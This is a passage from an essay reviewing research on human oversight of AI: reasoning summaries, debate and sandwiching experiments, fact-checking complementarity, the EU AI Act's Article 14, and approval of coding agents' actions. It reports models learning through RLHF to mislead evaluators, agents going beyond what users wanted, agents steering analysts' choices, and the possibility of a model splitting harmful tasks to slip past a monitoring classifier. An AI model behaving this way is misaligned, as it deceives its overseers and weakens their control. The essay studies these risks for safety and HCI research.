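Neither acceptance nor a trust rating shows whether readers examined the reasoning. In Park and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, people who agreed with the model and trusted it more also caught fewer errors. The researchers think trust mostly reflected agreement with the model's verdict. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who spots an error has good reason to trust the model less.

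### A summary for users, the original for monitors

According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text. DeepSeek's R1 makes the full text available. Summaries could offer a compromise between the needs of users and safety monitors. The developer does not train the original reasoning, which the monitors read, and another model writes a short, clear version for users. Designers can then revise the summary as often as they like without putting training pressure on the original.

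This is a more sensible arrangement than training one text to please both readers, but it works only if the two texts are really separate. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites evidence that indirect pressure can also reshape the reasoning. If the same model writes both texts and is rewarded for a pleasing summary, its reasoning may change too. Using a separate model for the summaries reduces this risk. Developers also need to check that they haven't accidentally penalized the reasoning, for instance by comparing how often the reasoning mentions shortcuts with how often the solutions contain them, as Google did.

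For users, the greater danger is what the summary omits. The hospital assistant's reasoning might be summarized as "Considered the patient's weight, kidney function and severity of infection, and confirmed the standard dose." This is accurate but leaves out that the assistant thought a lower dose was normal and deferred to the physician. Omissions are hard to notice, and Park and colleagues suggest that people may fill in a missing step themselves, as they do in everyday arguments that leave a premise unstated. A summary leaves out most of the original reasoning, and its readers can't compare it with the original.

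Summaries also tend to remove hesitation and contradiction, which make a text tiresome to read but can warn readers that an answer is wrong. If a developer trains the summarizer on user ratings, the summary comes under the same pressure to please users that the original no longer faces. The physician would then decide on the dose using a summary that is more pleasant but less honest than the original the safety team reads.

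Showing physicians what the monitor finds would help. If the monitor detects that the assistant deferred to the physician's guess, the screen could display a plain warning next to the dose. HCI researchers know how to test whether physicians notice such warnings and act on them, and how many false alarms it takes before physicians ignore them.

Hospitals, universities and others outside the company also cannot repeat the monitor's work if they see only summaries. This already limits research. Palod and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 because closed models do not provide their full reasoning, and they had GPT-4o-mini write the summaries, so their results may not apply to the summaries that users of commercial products read.

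Some researchers doubt that developers should leave the original untrained at all. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a late stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information. If $R$ is the reasoning, $Y$ the output and $H$ the uncertainty about it, then

$$I(R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

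If the assistant recommends the full dose half the time and a reduced dose half the time, the uncertainty about its recommendation is one bit. Its reasoning provides the whole bit if it always reveals which dose will follow, and none if it fits either dose equally well. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. Earlier training had made the reasoning of three sets of models less informative, and the method made that reasoning easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded in this way.

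This is promising, but reasoning can predict an output without giving its cause. "The patient weighs 80 kilograms and has a severe infection, so the full dose is right" provides the whole bit of information about the output but leaves out the physician's guess. Somewhat reassuringly, the researchers did find that the method made the final answer depend more on the reasoning. Auditors would still need tests with known causes, or evidence from the model's activations, to check whether the reasoning mentions the real causes.

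Similar tests could show how much a summary loses. Let $m$ be the share of problems that the original reasoning mentions, $k$ the share of those mentions that survive in the summary, and $d$ the share of surviving mentions that readers notice. The share of problems that users learn about from the summary is then

$$P = m \times k \times d$$

At the end of Google's run, $m$ was about 0.64. If a summary kept half of the mentions ($k = 0.5$) and readers noticed half of those ($d = 0.5$), users would learn about 16 percent of the shortcuts. Alignment researchers already work on $m$, and HCI researchers have good methods for measuring $d$. When a company shows users only summaries, it alone can measure $k$, because it has both texts.

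## AI-assisted judges: overseeing answers people cannot check alone

A patient can read every line of the hospital assistant's reasoning and still not know whether the dose is right. Alignment researchers expect that as models improve, experts will face the same difficulty, so they look for ways AI can help people judge answers they could not check alone. Whether these methods work depends partly on how people respond to arguments, which is a question for psychology.

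Irving and Askell (2019) made this point in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* while working at OpenAI. They focused on debate, a method Irving had proposed a year earlier with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a person reads the transcript and picks a winner. Training rewards each system only for winning. The hope is that the honest system will win, because it can expose its opponent's lies. In the hospital, one system might argue for the full antibiotic dose and the other for a reduced one. If the physician had forgotten about the patient's kidneys, the second system would bring them up.

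Debate could also make things worse. Irving and Askell expected it to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A careful judge could follow an argument to a conclusion they would not have reached alone, but a prejudiced judge would teach the systems to appeal to prejudice. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only if judges are above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether people are above it.

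Models could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters. They adapted the idea from HCI, where researchers sometimes have a hidden person play the part of a machine. In one of their informal trials, two debaters argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, but each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater never noticed, and the judge sided with the liar.

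Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to find out whether training improves judges, whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, and whether groups judge better than individuals. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, they wrote that the company was hiring full-time social scientists to run such experiments.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, which uses a model whose knowledge falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. The non-experts stand in for future experts overseeing a model whose knowledge exceeds their own, but in the experiment today's experts can still catch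 the mistakes.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, using answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with a model while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group had exam questions from many school and professional subjects, and the other had questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question.

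| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Individuals using the model scored about 10 points higher on both tasks than either the person or the model alone, so they pass the complementarity test that most human-AI teams fail. But each group had only four people, after the researchers excluded a fifth person from each for scoring far higher than the others without help (84 and 89 percent). Excluding them makes sense in a study of non-experts, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which real overseers do not.

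The vote combined participants' answers according to their confidence. On the exam questions, it reached maximum confidence for 84 of the 100 answers, and 19 percent of those were wrong. About 16 of the group's 22 errors were among these answers. A supervisor who rechecked only the doubtful answers would have missed most of the errors.

Some participants found it useful to ask the model for individual facts before asking for its answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. They had independently come up with a method similar to the interfaces that make people think first. Bowman and colleagues noticed the resemblance to HCI findings and cite the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

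### Debate before a judge who has not read the text

Early debate experiments with human judges were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer difficult reading questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results with debaters who knew something the judge did not. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments, with quotations that a program had checked against the text.

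The researchers compared debate with "consultancy," in which a single model argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong in half the cases. They began with 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with each other and explained their decisions. People who saw only the question and the two possible answers chose correctly 60 percent of the time. Accuracy was 78 percent with a consultant and 88 percent with a debate. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

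When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a consultant. This result matters more for alignment, because training on human approval pushes models to be persuasive, and a method that turns persuasiveness into accuracy would be very valuable. However, this trend comes from AI judges. Khan and colleagues also point out that without the checked quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

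People often have opinions before a debate starts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were skeptics. Debates raised accuracy from 63 to 70 percent, while a consultant left it almost unchanged (61 percent before, 60 after).

The consultant did badly largely because it was wrong half the time by design. The published counts imply that people were right in 84 percent of sessions with a correct consultant and in 37 percent of sessions with a wrong one. If $q$ is the share of cases in which the consultant is right, then

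$$A_{\text{consultant}} = 0.84\,q + 0.37\,(1-q)$$

This exceeds the 70 percent that people reached with debates once $q$ is above about 0.7, assuming that people would respond to a better consultant in the same way, so a reasonably good single adviser would beat the debate on average accuracy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a user typically reviews one model's answer. The comparison with consultancy is therefore most informative about an adviser that nobody has reason to trust, the case that worries alignment researchers.

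*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while accuracy with a consultant went from 51 to 49 percent. The debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because there were two possible answers and guessing would give 50 percent. The debate group's final score corresponds to 53 of 92 people, which is not clearly better than guessing. The group also started with unusually few right answers, so part of the improvement may be regression to the mean. These debaters had no hidden text to quote from, which probably explains much of the gap between this result and the 88 percent in the story experiment.

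Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better. When they combined individual verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy reached 65 percent, the best result in the study. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not make them more accurate (63 percent before, 62 after). Weaker AI models were less promising judges. Debate made some of them more accurate and others less accurate, which is a problem for developers who hope to replace human judges with cheap models.

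Irving and Askell's worry about prejudice also remains. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) sorted human judges' explanations by type of reasoning. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but no type of reasoning protected judges from the biases studied.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In 2023, Ruiqi Zhong's worry that models could learn to mislead their raters was mostly theoretical. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by comparing small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They did not instruct the models to deceive anyone.

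In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They could consult the story, and they earned more for correct decisions. The researchers trained one version of the model on ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences expressed by users of a public chatbot website.

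In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they imitated how people check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had written two or three simple tests per program, so training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
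|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. The story models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong.

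The last column measures what HCI researchers call overreliance. The experiments on Marvin and Theta measured it for an AI that stayed the same. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training can raise it by 18 to 24 points even when the interface doesn't change. So a hospital that had tested its assistant for overreliance would have to test it again after an update.

The evaluators worked under time limits and would presumably have caught more errors with more time. The answer key for the stories came from people who had no time limit. But raters who produce training data often work quickly too, so the time limits are realistic. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) sensibly concludes that developers should use people's approval in training only if they also check it against independent measures of how good the oversight is.

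Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's activations. It had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models in this study. Audits of models with an implanted motive are still useful, but a tool that succeeds in one may not detect misleading behavior that ordinary training produces.

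### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

A method for overseeing AI can fail because the AI's help misleads the overseer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied this problem in a task that already matters, checking whether sentences written by Gemini are true. They used 1,918 sentences labeled by trained fact-checkers and built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict.

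The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences. Raters from the recruitment platform Prolific were right on 75.1 percent individually and on 80.6 percent by majority vote. To combine the two, the researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and treated the level of agreement among usable answers as its confidence. They gave people the 280 sentences on which this confidence was lowest. People were right on 71.3 percent of these and the AI on only 60.5 percent. If $s$ is the share of sentences that people decide, and both accuracies refer to those sentences alone, the gain over the AI working alone is

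$$\text{gain} = s\,(A_{\text{human}} - A_{\text{AI}})$$

Here the gain is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points, which raises overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The formula also shows that an AI assistant has to make people more accurate on the sentences where the assistant itself is least reliable.

The researchers gave separate groups of about 70 raters different parts of the AI's output, and gave one group no help. They counted it as overreliance if raters with help did worse than unaided raters where the AI was wrong. This comparison separates the AI's influence from people's own errors, which the counts for Theta could not do. The table covers the 280 difficult sentences, and "no clear change" means the difference from unaided raters was not statistically significant.

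| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
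| Two fact-checks with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Quotations together with search results were the only help that significantly improved raters' overall accuracy, from 67.3 to 73.3 percent. When the AI was right, this help raised accuracy from 71 to 79 percent. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64 percent with the help and 62 percent without it. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent when the AI was right, but the published averages imply that accuracy fell to about 45 percent when the AI was wrong. Accuracy fell even though the display warned raters that the information could be misleading.

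Neither the verdict alone nor the pair of opposing fact-checks produced a clear change. The verdict alone may still have done some harm that was too small to detect in a group of this size. The opposing fact-checks resembled a very short debate, but raters may have ignored them. They contained twice as much text as any other display, and the AI had not been trained to argue for both sides. Unlike the judges of the science fiction stories, these raters could also look things up themselves.

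The results fit the earlier HCI findings on Marvin's and Theta's explanations, and on links to sources. Jain and colleagues cite Bansal, Buçinca and Vaccaro, among many others, and describe helping human raters to reason better as "fundamentally a Human-Computer Interaction (HCI) problem." Here alignment researchers improved their experiment by using HCI's results, definitions and methods.

Jain and colleagues did not confirm one of the findings they borrowed, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues' result that larger rewards for accuracy reduce overreliance. They offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80 percent right. Among these raters, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on cases the AI got wrong than those who had no help.

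The best overall result, 91.3 percent, came from combining a majority vote of raters who saw quotations with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences. Some of the improvement over 89.3 percent may be due to practice, because the researchers let people from earlier rounds take part again. In a later round, unaided raters scored 82.7 percent on the full set, up from 75.1 percent. By then the quotations no longer helped, and the display with reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate overall.

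Rishub Jain led two follow-ups that tried to extend the approach. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on subjects ranging from science to detecting deception. Combining people's answers with the AI's raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. When the AI's confidence was low, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations helped them, but mainly because they adopted correct suggestions.

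*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three raters were right 62.5 percent of the time and the AI 65.3 percent. Their mistakes differed enough that someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78 percent, but no method came close to that. On questions the AI had got wrong, raters were right 37 percent of the time without help, but only 21 percent when they saw three possible answers from the AI, with reasons. On detailed unsafe plans, their accuracy fell from 90 to 81 percent.

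The second result should worry anyone who plans to give safety reviewers an AI assistant, although Shi and colleagues caution that their observational comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the drop. Neither follow-up tested quotations without a verdict, the only display that had worked.

### Stronger models and more experienced overseers

An alignment researcher could object that the fact-checking method works only while people are still better than the AI at something. In the formula, the gain disappears once the AI matches people on the sentences it finds hardest. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. Jain and colleagues themselves expect experts who can supply correct labels to become harder to find, and without labels nobody can tell whether the help is working. Debate is an attempt to prepare for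 that situation, since its supporters need the judge only to recognize the better argument, not to know the answer.

Many oversight methods break a hard question into parts that a person should be able to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some of these parts will require judgments on which experts disagree, such as how much weight to give an experiment. In the hospital, two kidney specialists might disagree about how far to reduce the dose for a patient with a life-threatening infection. Even if a debate presented both views clearly, there could be no correct answer for the physician to recognize.

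HCI research raises a different doubt, about the people in the experiments. Bansal and colleagues' caution about their own crowd workers applies here too, since most participants in the debate and fact-checking studies were paid raters who worked for a few hours at most. A physician, by contrast, might use the same assistant for years, under a hospital policy or a law that makes the physician responsible for the result.

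Google DeepMind's data support this doubt, since a few rounds of practice changed which kinds of help worked. Experience could also make people less watchful. If the hospital assistant makes one serious mistake in several hundred recommendations, the physician may stop looking for mistakes, as the Uber safety operator stopped watching the road. None of these experiments tested people when errors were that rare. The raters saw difficult sentences on which the AI was wrong about 40 percent of the time, and in a debate the judge knows that one side is wrong.

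For assistants already in use, the doubt about participants is the more urgent of the two, because a three-minute test cannot predict how hospital staff will behave in their second year of using one. But an HCI study that followed physicians for two years with an unchanging assistant would miss what Wen and colleagues found. Researchers could study both problems by training an assistant on physicians' approval and having physicians use successive versions for several months on simulated patients. The assistant would occasionally recommend a wrong dose, at a realistic rate. Some physicians would see a verdict with reasons, some a debate, and some only quotations from the dosing guidelines. Researchers would measure the share of wrong doses that physicians approve and whether it rises with each new version of the assistant.

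## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and in approving agents' actions

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk, a category that covers many uses in medicine, hiring, credit and policing. Requiring oversight doesn't ensure that the overseer catches errors, and a physician whom the law puts in charge of doses can still miss a wrong one. Developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks through actions such as running commands and sending messages, have often relied on a simpler form of oversight in which the agent asks a person for permission before it acts. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this works badly, for reasons that psychologists described decades ago.

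### What Article 14 requires

The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and it must either build in safeguards or specify measures for the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

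- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

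These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A dosing assistant that counts as a medical device would probably belong to the second group.

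Article 14 names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a law, and HCI researchers can fairly see this as a success. But it only requires that overseers can remain aware of the bias, and awareness may not help much. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters followed the AI's mistakes despite an on-screen warning. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An alignment researcher would add that the right to override an output is useful only to someone who can tell that the output is bad.

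### Why people are poor monitors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained why automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. An operator who rarely runs the plant loses practice, but an emergency demands more skill than normal operation. Watching is also hard, because even motivated people cannot concentrate for much longer than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

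Bainbridge also saw that if a computer makes decisions because it makes them better than people do, the person checking those decisions has no good basis for rejecting one. Amodei and other alignment researchers described a similar difficulty 33 years later, under the name "scalable oversight." Engineers had still not solved the older problems when Strauch published a later review titled *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*.

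*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews the experimental evidence. People missed an automated system's failures mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and they missed more when the system had been consistently reliable. This happened to both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not prevent it. Automation bias also affected teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. These findings cast doubt on two of the safeguards in Article 14. Telling overseers about automation bias is a form of instruction, and two people who confirm the same face match may both defer to the machine.

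Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks weak oversight can be worse than none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 40 such policies and concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. The policies therefore legitimize flawed algorithms, because an agency can point to the person in charge instead of fixing the system. They also help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. If the physician signs off on a wrong dose, the hospital and the developer can blame the physician.

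Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public reviews and approves the plan. This is a stricter and more useful test than Article 14, but it is hard to put into practice because few agencies have run the necessary experiments. The evidence also needs to come from realistic working conditions. Green later told the Financial Times that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, in remarks quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

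### How well do people check an agent's requests?

Most coding agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, so Article 14 does not govern how they ask for permission. But they provide some of the best data on this kind of oversight, because the companies that run them can count every answer. For a long time, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) adds that the more requests users see, the less attention they pay to each.

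The approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. If 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a perfect approver accepts 99.5 percent of them. Researchers have to plant harmful requests to find out whether people notice them.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The published totals imply these counts.

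| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. Using both in sequence would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the 937 the classifier stopped alone.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Parasuraman and Manzey would have predicted the decline, but it is more surprising that testers who had hardly started still approved about five of every six dangerous commands. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the failure. Some testers may not have read the command, and others may have read it without understanding what it would do.

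People might be more careful with their own code than with a test project where they had nothing to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because users get more work out of an agent that does not stop to ask. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large to dismiss easily for these reasons.

### An illustrative example with 1,000 requests

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests in a day, and 5 of them are harmful and spread evenly through the day. The approver starts out able to catch 80 percent of harmful requests, far more than Anthropic's testers, but this chance halves with every 200 requests. After $k$ requests it is

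$$c(k) = 0.8 \times 2^{-k/200}$$

Averaged over the whole day, the chance is about 22 percent. The approver catches 1.1 of the 5 harmful requests and lets 3.9 through.

Suppose a filter decides which requests the person sees. Over the first 100 requests, the average chance of catching a harmful one is about 68 percent, so a good filter helps a lot.

| What the approver sees | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests that pass |
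|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 requests | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 100 requests, including all 5 harmful ones | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 requests, including 4 of the harmful ones | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 requests picked at random | 0.3 | 4.7 |

The filter works better than asking about every request as long as it sends the approver at least a third of the harmful ones. But asking less often without regard to risk is worse than asking every time, because most of the harmful requests then never reach a person.

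The result is much worse with the testers' catch rates. If people see all 1,000 requests and catch 17 percent of harmful ones in the first 50 and 5 percent after that, they catch about 0.3 of the 5 harmful ones on average. A perfect filter that showed them only 50 requests, including all the harmful ones, would raise this to 0.85, so more than four would still get through. Asking less often mainly helps people who can recognize a harmful request when they are paying attention, so designers may also have to change what the request shows. For example, "This will delete branches that three colleagues are using" is easier to judge than the command that does it.

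### Handing routine checks to another model

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In auto mode, the classifier reviews actions that could do damage and blocks the risky ones, and Claude then usually looks for a safer approach. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

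Many users had already stopped reviewing requests. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without the classifier, these users' requests would have gone unreviewed.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and found that the classifier did worse on a set of real cases when its input included the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. Marvin's explanations had misled people in a similar way in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Neither of Anthropic's two posts on auto mode cites that work or any research on human factors, although "approval fatigue," the problem auto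 mode is meant to solve, is close to what Parasuraman and Manzey called complacency.

The classifier makes mistakes too. In March it let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves and says that auto mode does not replace careful human review. The August comparison shows that the classifier does better than a typical approver, but it doesn't show that the classifier does better than a careful one.

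Data from real use are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the risk of the task.

The most serious objection comes from alignment research. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, because it had examples of those. Anthropic does not expect models now in use to have aims of their own, but a model that did could learn which actions pass and split a harmful task into steps that look harmless. A classifier trained by the same company as the agent might also have the same blind spots. The tests by Taylor and colleagues suggest that using one model to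 monitor another is becoming less dependable. A tired person misses harmful requests more or less at random, but a classifier may have a fixed gap that an agent could learn to exploit repeatedly.

Bainbridge's argument also applies here. When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to take over just when something seems to be wrong, after a long stretch with little reason to follow the work.

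### Giving people fewer and larger decisions

The other remedy changes what the person is asked to approve. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. People seem to engage more with a plan, which they can compare with what they wanted, than with one command out of hundreds. But the higher rejection rate is not yet evidence of better safety, because a user may reject a plan for being inelegant.

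Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users of Claude Code move toward this kind of oversight on their own. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 percent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by watching it and stepping in when necessary. It advises lawmakers to ask whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene, and not to require approval of every action.

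That advice is compatible with Article 14, which requires a way to stop the system but not human approval of every action. However, the evidence for active monitoring is weaker than it appears. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Preventing harm was not among the common reasons listed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

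Designers could also borrow a technique from airport security, where software inserts fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Screeners then see threats often enough to keep looking for them, and their employers learn how many they miss. An agent could occasionally ask permission to do something plainly dangerous, as in Anthropic's study, and tell the user immediately afterward that it was a test.

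Having people make larger decisions does not help, though, if the agent steers those decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts used a coding agent to study data and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysts had to make four choices about the analysis, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favor, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

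The analysts followed the agent's preference on 86 percent of these choices, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Its preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the four earlier preferences alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. A supervisor could therefore make the final decision carefully and still have let the agent determine it several steps earlier.

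Most of the analysts seemed unaware of this. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Article 14 relies on overseers remaining aware of automation bias, but most of these skilled professionals did not seem to recognize it in themselves.

Neither option was wrong, so this was not overreliance in the usual sense. Herdagdelen and colleagues build on HCI research on overreliance, which they note usually needs a correct answer to measure against. Random assignment removes the need for a correct answer, because people who decide for themselves should not systematically follow a coin flip. For alignment researchers, the worry is that a model with a slight but consistent preference could shape many decisions without making a false statement. Having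 people write down their own choices first, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, is a partial defense, but it may not be enough, because many of the analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent argued against it.

### Measuring oversight inside a company

At companies where agents do much of the work, even a well-designed task can overwhelm the people supervising it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Some employees now build tools to keep track of the agents instead.

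In September 2026, shortly after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, Anthropic proposed three measurements that leading companies could publish. They cover how much AI research AI does itself, how well agents' actions are overseen, and how companies allocate their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the second as the company's ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains the concern that agents, which now pass dozens of tasks to other agents, will gradually start making the important decisions.

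Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, so that they can check the numbers. Outside checks matter because a company that reports on its own oversight has a reason to choose measures that make it look good.

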